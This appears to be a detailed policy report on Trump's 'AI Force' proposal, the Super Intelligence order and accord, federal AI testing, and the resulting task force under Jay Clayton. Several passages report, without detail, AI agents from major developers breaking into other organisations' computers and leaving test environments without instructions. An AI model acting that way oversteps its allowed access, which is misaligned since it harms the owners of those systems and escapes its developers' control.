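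One decent reply is that some secrecy protects the public, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into a bank would help others do the same. Another is that Trump proposed to work through the justice system, and American criminal trials are normally open. But that covers only cases that reach a courtroom, and investigations that end without charges usually remain confidential.

The government later announced an interagency task force instead of a military branch, which so far counts against Klippenstein's main prediction. His concern about secrecy is harder to dismiss because the task force's leader also runs the intelligence agencies.

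### Midterm politics

Several journalists attributed the post to the coming election. Yildirim thought public anxiety might have pushed Trump to act on AI, or at least to appear to, and that the effort might include public relations for the technology. Smith (2026), in *Trump thinks AI needs its own "Force" now*, mentioned the promise of a czar alongside Republicans' growing worries about data centers.

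Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, disputed Trump's claim that the "Radical Left" had invented the backlash. She cited a New York Times and Siena College poll in which 47 percent of Republicans opposed building data centers to power AI. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had also broken with Trump by saying the data center companies had dug their own grave. Stan also disputed Trump's claim that the campaign against data centers had largely failed, noting that New York had paused permits for large projects.

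Trump was partly right about partisanship, since the same poll found 75 percent of Democrats opposed. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) had reported in July that attitudes were becoming more negative and more polarized. But nearly half of Republicans were also opposed, so the opposition was unlikely to be purely a Democratic invention.

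The best reply to the charge of electioneering is that voters want politicians to respond to their concerns, and a proposal can be sound even if its author wants votes. The election may well explain why Trump wrote something that week, but it does not explain why he chose the AI Force, which was a poorly designed response to anger about data centers. A search for "BAD" in AI would have done nothing for people who objected to a new data center's water use or its effect on their electricity bills. Trump also used the post to tell them that data centers were good for their communities.

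### Critics on the right and at Public Citizen

Some of Trump's allies had already asked for much stricter rules than existing law. Humans First, which calls itself a conservative social movement, sent him a letter warning that frontier models threatened American security, children, workers and "way of life". According to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*, the signatories included the group's chairwoman, the activist Amy Kremer, and about three dozen church leaders. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, told Axios that "mandatory testing and government approval" was a "must".

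The letter predated the AI Force, so it does not assess the proposal, but it shows that Trump's opponents on AI safety included people who could not plausibly be called the radical left. Humans First also wanted the United States to lead the world in AI, but responsibly. Trump's supporters could give the usual reply that licensing slows down every developer.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had attacked an earlier White House proposal for AI legislation. In *Trump Releases ‘Disgraceful’ AI Framework to Serve Big Tech*, the group's co-president, Robert Weissman, said the plan protected large technology companies "at the expense of everyday Americans". The group objected in particular that it would weaken the states' power to set their own AI rules. The AI Force post did not mention the states, so only the broader complaint about favoring the industry applies to it.

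In proposing the AI Force, Trump promised to look for "BAD" without saying whose conduct or data officials would examine. That was an obvious question for civil liberties groups to raise, but none is on record as doing so. Existing law generally requires investigators to get a warrant to read private messages, but a body with an undefined target would still have needed clear rules.

### Growth and competition with China

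Supporters of the AI Force cared more about the economy. The conservative site RedState welcomed the post the same afternoon and praised the attack on Democrats in the headline of Clark (2026), *Trump Unveils ‘AI Force,’ Rightly Slams 'Radical Left Dumocrat' Hoaxes*. Representative Rich McCormick and Trump himself made the more substantial case that AI would make the country richer and that China would benefit if America slowed down.

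The growth argument has some support at the local level. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centers, collects so much tax from them that it has lowered the rate homeowners pay. Other places may have offered tax breaks that leave them with less, and a finished data center employs far fewer people than its construction does. Pantazi reported that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, in her campaign email the evening before the post, warned Congress not to bail out the technology companies if the "AI bubble" burst.

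The argument about China is a reason to avoid needless delay. It is less useful for deciding what the AI Force should do, and it gives no reason for a body meant to speed up the industry to investigate it too. People who want to beat China may still want safety tests, partly because a serious accident could set American AI back.

### What the polls asked

The closest thing to a poll on the announcement was a vote Trump held among his Truth Social followers on a new name for AI. Stan counted 62,329 votes with 21 hours left. The vote was not about the AI Force, and Trump's followers are not a representative sample of the public.

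Public opinion of Trump's record on AI was poor before he proposed the AI Force. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) reported that 57 percent of respondents thought he had handled AI poorly, seven points more than in March. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of likely voters, 52 percent disapproved of his AI policy. The survey's one-page summary names no pollster, which is a reason for caution, but the result is close to UMass Poll's.

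In the survey, 77 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40 percent approved of his AI policy, and 42 percent were unsure. Many of his supporters had apparently not made up their minds about AI, so he still had a chance to persuade them.

When asked to choose a priority for AI, 76 percent of respondents picked safety and 12 percent picked innovation. Republicans answered almost the same way. But 55 percent thought Trump put innovation first, and 13 percent thought he put safety first, so a promise to look for "BAD" addressed a political weakness. The question about priorities does not measure support for regulation, because someone who puts safety first might still think existing law is enough.

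The public also took the danger more seriously than Trump did. Pantazi cited a poll by Politico and Public First in which 63 percent of adults saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity. The poll does not show that these fears are right. In October, Bull (2026) reported similar unease in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

Fear of AI did not make it the main issue for most voters. Boudreau (2026) of Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, reported in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* that the share naming AI as a policy priority had more than doubled since December, but only to 16 percent, far below the cost of living and jobs. Many people trusted neither party on AI, and a majority used it at least once a day.

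Polls on data centers, including YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) and the UMass survey, agree closely. In October, Cawley (2026) reported in *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* that nearly two-thirds opposed new facilities. Even among the strongest supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, UMass found that 42 percent opposed a local data center and 25 percent favored one.

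UMass also asked people to explain their answers in their own words. Environmental damage and the use of natural resources came up most often, in 28 percent of responses, followed by land use and local disruption (15 percent), distrust of AI and its industry (13 percent) and utility bills (10 percent). Jesse Rhodes, one of the poll's directors, concluded that opposition to data centers should not be treated as a proxy for a general fear of AI. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported that worry about AI's environmental effects had grown over the past year.

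| Poll | Date | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Economist/YouGov** | 28–31 August | Americans | Whether building new data centers is good or bad for the country | 51% bad, 20% good |
| **UMass Poll** | Published 14 September | 1,000 people | Support for an AI data center "in your local community" | 65% oppose, 11% support |
| **UMass Poll** | Published 14 September | 1,000 people | How well Trump has handled AI | 57% poorly, 23% well |
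| **New York Times–Siena** | Published 15 September | 1,503 likely voters | Building data centers to power AI | 61% oppose |
| ***Trump and AI*** | 15–16 September | 1,007 likely voters | "Do you approve or disapprove of Donald Trump's handling of AI policy?" | 19% approve, 52% disapprove |
| ***Trump and AI*** | 15–16 September | 1,007 likely voters | "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" | 76% safety, 12% innovation |
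| **Politico–Public First** | Published 16 September | US adults | The risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| **AP-NORC and University of Chicago** | Published 16 September | Americans | Concern about AI's environmental impact | 53% highly concerned |
| **AP-NORC** | Reported 8 October | Americans | The speed of AI development | 64% "too fast" |

### The local votes of 3 November

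On election day, some communities voted on measures to restrict data centers. Their presence on the ballot is evidence against Trump's claim that the campaign against data centers had largely failed.

The data center votes are a poor guide to national opinion, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized. They also don't measure opinion on the AI Force, since a resident could want the government to pursue AI-enabled fraud and still vote against a data center nearby.

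## Which other federal bodies and agreements covered the same ground?

When Trump proposed the AI Force, the federal government already had offices that promoted AI, tested frontier models, coordinated the repair of software flaws and challenged state AI laws in court. None existed mainly to investigate AI companies. Ten days later, the Super Intelligence order changed the government's official term for the technology, and six executives promised in the Super Intelligence accord that their companies would police themselves.

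### The bodies that already existed

| Body or program | Legal basis | Who runs it | What it can do | Promotes or polices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White House Office of Science and Technology Policy** | Act of Congress, 1976 | Michael Kratsios | Advises the president, drafts policy and coordinates agencies | Mostly promotes |
| **National Cyber Director** | Act of Congress, 2021 | Sean Cairncross, as of September | Plans cyber strategy and reviews agencies' cyber budgets | Neither; works on defense |
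| **Center for AI Standards and Innovation** | Commerce Department decision, without a founding law | The department's standards agency, NIST | Tests models by agreement and writes voluntary guidelines | Both, but cannot punish anyone |
| **AI Litigation Task Force** | Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | The attorney general | Challenges state AI laws in court | Promotes |
| **Gold Eagle**, the vulnerability clearinghouse | Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | The Treasury, with other agencies | Collects reports of software flaws and coordinates repairs | Neither; works on defense |
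| **Frontier model testing** | Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber agency CISA | Examines models before release if developers agree | Checks models, but cannot block them |

Kratsios's office writes much of the government's AI policy but has no inspectors or prosecutors. On 23 September he told the United Nations Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) reports that he also cited American work on model testing, cybersecurity and law enforcement tools against harmful uses. This was roughly the mixture Trump had promised four days earlier, but spread across existing agencies.

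The Center for AI Standards and Innovation came closest to combining both of Trump's aims. The Commerce Department set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took "Safety" out of the name and also told it to protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules. That autumn it tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them weaker and less secure than American ones. The center's duty to promote American AI makes it an awkward judge of foreign competitors, though its finding may well be right.

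The center depends on the companies' cooperation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements in which Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not cover every frontier developer or require NIST to publish its findings.

### A task force that sues states

Pam Bondi, then the attorney general, set up the AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026. Its only job is to challenge state AI laws. The order behind it, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), opens by linking American leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains".

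Its lawyers can argue that a state law conflicts with federal law, or that it violates the Constitution by burdening trade between states too heavily. Both arguments have weaknesses. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, and Congress had declined to block state AI laws by the time Trump signed this order. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a trade argument against California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. So a state AI law that affects companies elsewhere is not automatically invalid.

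This task force would have been poorly suited to the search for "BAD". It could even have hindered that search, because state officials did some of the policing that federal agencies did not. By mid-November, Delaware was investigating OpenAI and California was suing it. If the task force weakened the states' AI laws and no federal rules replaced them, companies would face less scrutiny overall.

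### Gold Eagle and the flood of software flaws

Executive Order 14409 required the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, working with the NSA and CISA and consulting the National Cyber Director. The clearinghouse launched as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days late.

AI models have become very good at finding software flaws, which creates a large volume of reports. If a bank, a security company and a federal agency each use AI to examine the same free program and find the same flaw, the volunteers who maintain the program receive three reports, perhaps along with hundreds of mistaken ones. The clearinghouse is supposed to prevent duplicate scans, confirm which flaws are real, rank them by urgency and help distribute the repairs. Egypt Independent's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026), a reprinted CNN report, described its purpose as coordinating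 defenses across critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not said at the launch which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would fit with CISA's existing programs. *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap* (Hsiao, 2026) noted that analysts were already asking whether it could get flaws repaired as well as found. A month later, experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to fix first. That would still be useful, because few hospitals or water utilities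 have enough staff to repair everything at once.

The Congressional Research Service noted that the order relied on existing funds and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. It also warned that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers.

heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, a critical German account of the order, worried more about the government itself. It argued that the NSA and its partners would control the flaws they found and decide when anyone fixed them, since the order did not require them to tell the public. The NSA does have mixed motives, because it defends American networks and also uses software flaws to spy on foreign ones. But the order gives it no power to stop a company or volunteer from repairing a flaw that they already know about. The greater danger is that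 the agency might keep quiet about a flaw that only it has found, which it could do before Gold Eagle existed.

### Testing frontier models before release

The same order set up a voluntary process for examining powerful models. In the text that the White House published, it has four steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack.
2. The NSA's director uses it to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
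3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help operators of critical infrastructure prepare.

An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A shorter wait makes it easier for companies to volunteer but gives testers less time to find unusual behavior.

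The Congressional Research Service said the process could miss a dangerous model if a developer refused to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short. The agencies had until 1 August to design the process. In late September, Kratsios was still citing model testing as part of the American approach. Outsiders cannot easily judge how thorough the testing is, because it is classified.

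More basically, the government's test measures only whether a model can hack, and a model that hacks very well when asked may never do so otherwise. Such a test would not have predicted that the agents in the summer's break-ins would act without instructions. Several of them also broke in during the companies' own tests, and a review that begins 30 days before release could easily come too late to prevent that.

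President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump canceled the order on his first day back in office. According to the Congressional Research Service, the focus has since shifted from AI safety, such as getting models to follow human values, to protecting AI and computer networks from attack.

In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, Trump also told the Director of National Intelligence, the defense and energy secretaries and the NSA to help companies secure their data centers and advanced AI technology. Jay Clayton inherited this task when he took over as Director of National Intelligence in August.

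### The White House meeting of 29 September

Nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders had lunch at the White House to discuss the risks of AI hours before Trump signed the order, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026). TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported that Trump also used the occasion to support building more data centers. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

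The accord signed that day is a separate agreement from the executive order, as Compton (2026) made clear in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Trump posted the accord online with a page of signatures, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, treated those pages as part of the order. Another order signed that day directed agencies to bring major public services onto America.gov, according to Open Magazine's *Artificial No More, Donald Trump Renames AI ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026).

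### The Super Intelligence order

The Super Intelligence order, Executive Order 14434, is about words. It has three main parts:

- Federal agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term.
- For now, SI includes everything that federal law already defines as AI.
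- Kratsios must propose a legal definition of SI for Congress within 60 days, which ended on 28 November, and recommend how the executive branch should adopt it.

The order creates no new body and gives nobody the power to test, license or investigate a model. Its only substantial assignment went to an adviser whose job was already to coordinate science policy. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the order as replacing one term with another. According to Stanciuc, the fact sheet argued that the old name implied the tools merely copied human thinking. The only consultation the order cites is Trump's Truth Social poll, in which 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence".

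The new term could cause more confusion than an ordinary change of name. The legal definition of AI covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set, including a spam filter. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would ban superintelligence in the usual, much narrower sense. A federal agency could now accurately report that it uses SI to sort its mail, even though the bill would not ban that system.

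Wiley's lawyers worried that federal documents could gradually stop matching state laws, international standards and companies' own compliance rules, which all refer to AI. The change had already begun by 2 October, when NIST announced on its website that it was updating its communications. The immediate effect on most companies is small because the order does not change which technologies the law covers.

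### The Super Intelligence accord

The accord comes much closer to the AI Force's subject. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists six signatories besides Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Other AI executives attended the meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, 2026). The list does not include Microsoft or Amazon, which both build AI models and run many of the data centers that other developers use.

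The signatories agreed that a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of protection:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
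- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

The line about hacking is plainly a response to the summer, when Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed incidents in which their models went beyond a test environment. The internal controls also cover more than the government's own testing, which concentrates on hacking. On paper, the accord dealt with risks that Executive Order 14409 had largely left out.

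Banks and other large companies use a similar arrangement to catch financial errors and fraud. It makes sense for AI because the people building a model are under pressure to release it, and somebody else should be able to tell the board that it isn't ready. But publicly traded American companies did not adopt all of these checks voluntarily. After the Enron and WorldCom frauds, Congress required independent audit committees, created a board to inspect the auditors and made it a crime for executives to knowingly certify false accounts.

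The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) quoted a description of it as "almost like a constitution", but courts can enforce a constitution. An independent committee may also have limited influence at a company controlled by one person. Zuckerberg, for example, holds most of the shareholder votes at Meta and could replace directors who displeased him.

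Signatories could still face consequences for breaking the accord, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers by breaking a public promise. Facebook, now Meta, accepted a commission order in 2012 after misleading users about privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it. A signatory that publicly claimed to hold independent audits but never did could face a similar complaint. Its lawyers would probably reply that the accord describes what companies should do and doesn't promise consumers anything in particular.

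The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The meetings could quickly spread good methods, especially for isolating models during tests, but they also carry some legal risk because customers were already suing AI companies over their agreement to slow development. The president's signature does not protect the companies from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defense from oil companies that had fixed prices with the knowledge of federal officials. Agreeing on how to secure a test is legally much safer than agreeing to delay a product, but the accord does not define the boundary between the two.

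According to Mascellino, the accord stated that it might eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. That was a notable concession from Trump, who had spent September arguing that existing law was enough. It was also vague, and the signatories did not need to wait for new laws or regulations before acting.

### What an AI Force could have added

Other officials and agencies were already doing much of what an AI Force would have done. Kratsios and the Commerce Department promoted AI, and the Justice Department had orders to prioritize crimes committed with it. Gold Eagle worked on the kind of cyberdefense that Guillaume Verdon wanted the AI Force to buy. The US Tech Force was recruiting technologists, and Executive Order 14409 had directed the federal personnel office to use it to hire more cybersecurity specialists. Defense One reported that Defense Secretary Pete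 Hegseth was planning an "Autonomous Warfare Command", which would have competed with the military version of the AI Force.

The clearest gap was in investigating accidents. When an airliner crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board finds out why and publishes its conclusions, but it doesn't prosecute anyone or write the rules. Nobody does this for AI agents. The FBI looks for crimes and the testing program examines models before release, so when a break-in is neither a provable crime nor part of a scheduled test, the company's own account of what went wrong can be the final one.

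A 2022 law on cyber incidents fills only part of this gap. It provides for rules requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks to CISA within 72 hours. But the victim must make the report, and two of the three organizations whose systems Anthropic's models entered had not noticed the intrusion. An AI Force could have invited developers to report such incidents and compared the reports across companies. It would have needed a new law to require reporting, and companies might have feared punishment, as pilots did when the FAA wanted their reports.

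Coordination was a second weakness. The testing program alone involved the Treasury, the NSA, CISA, NIST, Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, and the Treasury and the cyber director were already at odds. A small staff with Trump's support could have settled who was in charge, found money for Gold Eagle and made sure the testers' findings reached prosecutors. That role is more modest than a name modeled on the Space Force suggests, but it was probably the most useful one the AI Force could have filled without a new law.

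After the accord, there was also no agency responsible for checking whether the six companies had appointed auditors and board committees, or whether those auditors had found anything. An AI Force could have asked for the reports and published a list of the companies that refused. This would have cost little and put pressure on the signatories, but it would have been awkward for officials who were also supposed to "cherish" the industry.

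## Did the AI Force become the Super Intelligence Force?

The AI Force probably did become the Super Intelligence Force in practice, though the new body kept only part of what Trump had promised. On 4 October 2026, fifteen days after the AI Force post, he announced a federal AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its leader, Jay Clayton, also filled the czar's job that Trump had promised in September. But the search for "BAD" was reduced to a general promise to protect Americans. The conclusion that one body grew out of the other is an inference.

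### What Trump announced on 4 October

Trump used Truth Social again, but this time he named a leader and members and set out a chain of command. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes in full his description of the task force's job, which was to coordinate the federal government's effort to keep America ahead in "Super Intelligence". Trump compared the technology with the Industrial Revolution and the internet, as he had in September, and ended with a promise to "protect the interests, and improve the lives, of all Americans".

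Trump's wording leaves some doubt about whether the task force or the technology would protect people. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* treated protection as part of the task force's mandate, which is the more natural reading. But the promise comes straight after the comparison with the Industrial Revolution, so Trump could also have meant the technology.

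Fortune and ABC News both described a social media announcement, and neither mentioned an executive order or law behind the new body. A task force does not need a law, and this one adopted its charter in mid-October.

Early accounts differed on who was in charge. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that Clayton and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), would head it together. Open Magazine described a leadership team of four, adding Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. Fortune presented Clayton as the leader and the other three as members. Clayton may chair the group of four, but it is unclear what happens if they disagree.

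Ruberry also listed Vice President JD Vance, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks as members. Vance outranks everyone who leads the task force, and Clayton has no authority over the two secretaries. Their membership could help him, because decisions they have agreed to are more likely to last, but it also gives each of them an early chance to block a decision.

The task force was to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. About three dozen church leaders had already signed the Humans First letter asking Trump for mandatory testing. State governments were not on the list, although several were investigating AI companies or writing their own AI laws.

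Its one concrete assignment is a report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Ruberry said the report was due in 120 days, which would be 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement, or mid-February if counted from when the task force adopted its charter. It is not clear which date applies.

### Why the FTC chairman matters

Ferguson is the only one of the eight named members who runs a law enforcement agency. His agency, the FTC, polices unfair and deceptive business practices and shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. It cannot bring criminal charges, so it must refer suspected crimes to prosecutors.

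The Federal Trade Commission can also demand information without accusing anyone, because Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets it order companies to answer detailed questions about how they do business. In September 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the commission sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, about how companion chatbots affect children. It could send similar orders about AI agents that break into other companies' computers. Investigators would then have the companies' internal records to compare, without first proving that anyone intended a break-in.

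Ferguson's antitrust role matters to companies that want to slow development together, because the FTC can give an advisory opinion on whether it is likely to object to a planned agreement. Such an opinion would not stop private lawsuits like the one that customers filed in September.

Congress designed the FTC as an independent commission, but Ferguson now helps lead a group that reports to the White House. Trump had already dismissed the commission's two Democratic members in March 2025. A company under investigation could reasonably wonder whether its standing with the president affected the case, and its competitors could wonder the same if the commission dropped the case.

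### How it compares with the September post

| | AI Force post, 19 September | Super Intelligence Force | What carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Name** | AI Force | Super Intelligence Force | The word "Force" |
| **Legal form** | Not stated | Task force of existing officials, with a charter | Nothing to compare |
| **Promotion of the industry** | The government would "cherish" the industry and help it grow | Keep America in the lead | Most of it |
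| **Search for harm** | The government would look for "BAD" | Protect Americans' interests and report on AI's risks | A weaker version |
| **Criminal law** | Use the existing criminal and civil justice system | Rely on current law, with the FTC chairman but no prosecutor among the named members | Mainly the civil side |
| **Military character** | Comparison with the Space Force | Two Pentagon officials, no troops | Very little |
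| **Czar** | Promised "in the near future" | Clayton | All of it |

Trump promised in September to help the industry, but his October promise was to keep America ahead. The two goals usually call for the same policies, but export controls on advanced chips, for example, may help America's lead while reducing American chipmakers' sales. The October wording gives officials more room to refuse a company something it wants.

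The bigger change is in how the government would deal with harm. Trump had said that it would look for wrongdoing, which suggests investigators with cases to pursue. The task force has to write about risks instead. That is a weaker commitment in one respect, because a report can't stop anyone from doing harm. But it suits unintended break-ins by AI agents better than a search for criminals would, because the task force can examine why an incident happened and what rule might have prevented it.

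Suppose again that company A's agent enters company B's computers without anyone at A telling it to. Ferguson's commission could demand A's records, Michael could find out whether the Pentagon uses the same model, Kupor could lend technologists to an agency that lacked them, and Clayton could ask the National Security Agency (NSA) for technical help. A new AI Force would have started with none of these powers. But the announcement doesn't oblige any of the four to act, and the task force's overall duty to keep America ahead might discourage them from disclosing the incident.

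If Trump had intended the task force mainly to find "BAD", it would probably have included prosecutors, as George W. Bush's Corporate Fraud Task Force did. The eight officials named above do not include the attorney general or the FBI director. Both can still investigate AI companies, so their absence limits what the task force can coordinate more than it limits enforcement.

### Did Trump call it the same project?

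Trump did not mention the AI Force in the parts of his October post that Fortune, ABC News and Open Magazine quoted or described. According to Open Magazine, he presented the new body as building on the Super Intelligence accord of 29 September. Fortune also connected the new body with that day's White House meeting. Neither Fortune's report nor ABC News's mentioned the AI Force proposal.

There are still good reasons to connect them. Trump proposed a "Force" for AI and a czar, and two weeks later he announced a force for AI under someone the press immediately called the czar. Riley's (2026) headline was *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*. Between the two announcements, Trump had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" throughout the executive branch, which explains the different name. It would be odd for him to plan two separate forces and not say how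 they would divide the work.

The other explanation is that the task force grew out of the White House meeting, because the government needed somebody to deal with the companies that had signed the accord. This would account for the accord's place in the announcement and for the consultation list, which the September post did not have. Both explanations could be true. Trump's advisers, whom the AI Force post had surprised, may have used the preparations for the meeting to turn his idea into something they could set up.

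The czar is the strongest link between the AI Force and the Super Intelligence Force, because Trump made a specific promise and kept it. The Super Intelligence Force is better described as a successor to the AI Force than as a new name for it, since the Space Force comparison and most of the language about crime disappeared.

In a later account of Clayton's duties, *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*, Isenstadt and Curi (2026) also did not mention a separate AI Force. They described his work as intelligence director and AI czar, and a third job he took on in November. If Trump still intended a second body for AI, they would have had an obvious reason to explain how it related to the czar.

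### What Clayton said, and how people responded

Clayton's reliance on current law is close to Trump's position in September, though without Trump's claim that it would be easy. On 22 November Clayton told Fox News that AI was giving malicious actors more powerful tools and that critical infrastructure would need upgrades. Those remarks covered people who misuse AI, but not what the government should do about an agent that causes harm without a malicious user.

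The reviews Gold collected by 19 October were mostly positive, but they were about Clayton himself. It is much less clear how AI companies, lawmakers and safety groups judged the task force, although their earlier positions give some idea of what each could like or dislike about it.

Companies gained a known contact, which answered Adam Kovacevich's complaint about the lack of an organized leader. The task force also came without a license requirement or a mandatory test. Companies would worry most about the report, because a group that must decide what the federal government is responsible for could recommend new rules.

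People who want stricter oversight had less to welcome. Trump's announcement did not give the task force the right to examine models before their release, which Senator Mark Warner's bill would give its safety board. Senator Bernie Sanders was still seeking a ban on superintelligence in December, so the task force had evidently not satisfied him. The best argument in its favor is that public interest groups would get a hearing before the government settled its position. That hearing matters only if the report has to address what the groups say, and a promise to "reach out" does not require that.

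### The work up to 6 December

By 6 December 2026 the task force was 63 days old, slightly more than halfway to its 1 February deadline. A White House official told Isenstadt and Curi that Clayton had already worked closely with the National Security Council, the NSA and the office of the National Cyber Director through his AI role. That suggests regular contact with the security agencies, but the official was a colleague with an interest in presenting him as prepared for another job.

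It is also unclear how often the full task force has met, how many people work for it and whether it has reached any interim findings. Neither Fortune nor ABC News mentioned a budget in its account of the announcement. The task force can borrow its members' staff, but it may have trouble getting its own funding, because Congress's yearly spending laws generally bar agencies from pooling money for an interagency group that Congress has not approved.

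It is also unclear whether the task force has asked the public for written comments. The White House asked for comments on its AI action plan in 2025 and received more than 10,000 in about five weeks. A similar comment period would fit into the 57 days left before 1 February but leave little time to read the responses.

The public may not have a right to see much of this work. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally requires groups that advise the president to announce their meetings and open them to the public, but it exempts groups made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal officials. In 2005 a federal appeals court applied that exemption to Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, which had consulted oil and power companies in private, because the outsiders had no vote or veto over its decisions.

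Clayton's task force could use the same defense for its talks with AI companies. Sacks, who left his White House job in March, complicates that defense because he is a member of the task force, not just someone it consults. If he has a vote and does not count as a regular federal official, a court might find that the open-meeting rules apply.

### The White House after Susie Wiles

The task force was supposed to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, but she left that post a month later. On 6 November Trump announced that Stephen Miller, her deputy and one of his closest advisers, would replace her on 9 November. Whisnant (2026) reported in *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles* that she was moving to Trump's political operation, days after Republicans lost control of Congress.

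Her departure probably mattered more to AI policy than Clayton's title suggests. The Information's December article *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* called her the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for the previous eight months and described her as orchestrating the departments that worked on AI. Axios had earlier described her as having rarely dealt with the subject. Both accounts could be right about different months, since she may have taken charge because other officials kept clashing.

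If The Information is right, Clayton spent his first five weeks as czar with an effective coordinator above him. A chief of staff controls much of what reaches the president and can tell a Cabinet secretary that a decision is final. Clayton can do neither, so he needs a chief of staff who will do both for him.

Miller's main known intervention so far concerned personnel. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, lost his job in the week of 16 November. Miller had reportedly pushed for the change, arguing that Cairncross lacked the credentials (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*). Cairncross's exit may have ended the quarrel with the Treasury over AI, but it also removed an official with inside knowledge of the government's work on AI and hacking.

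The White House first named Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as acting cyber director. Within days it decided that Trump would instead nominate Davies for the permanent post, and Clayton would run the office until the Senate confirmed her. A White House official attributed the change to strong support for Davies. There is also a legal reason not to give her both roles, because the Federal Vacancies Reform Act generally bars an office's nominee from serving as its acting head. In the meantime, Davies is working in the office as Clayton's senior adviser.

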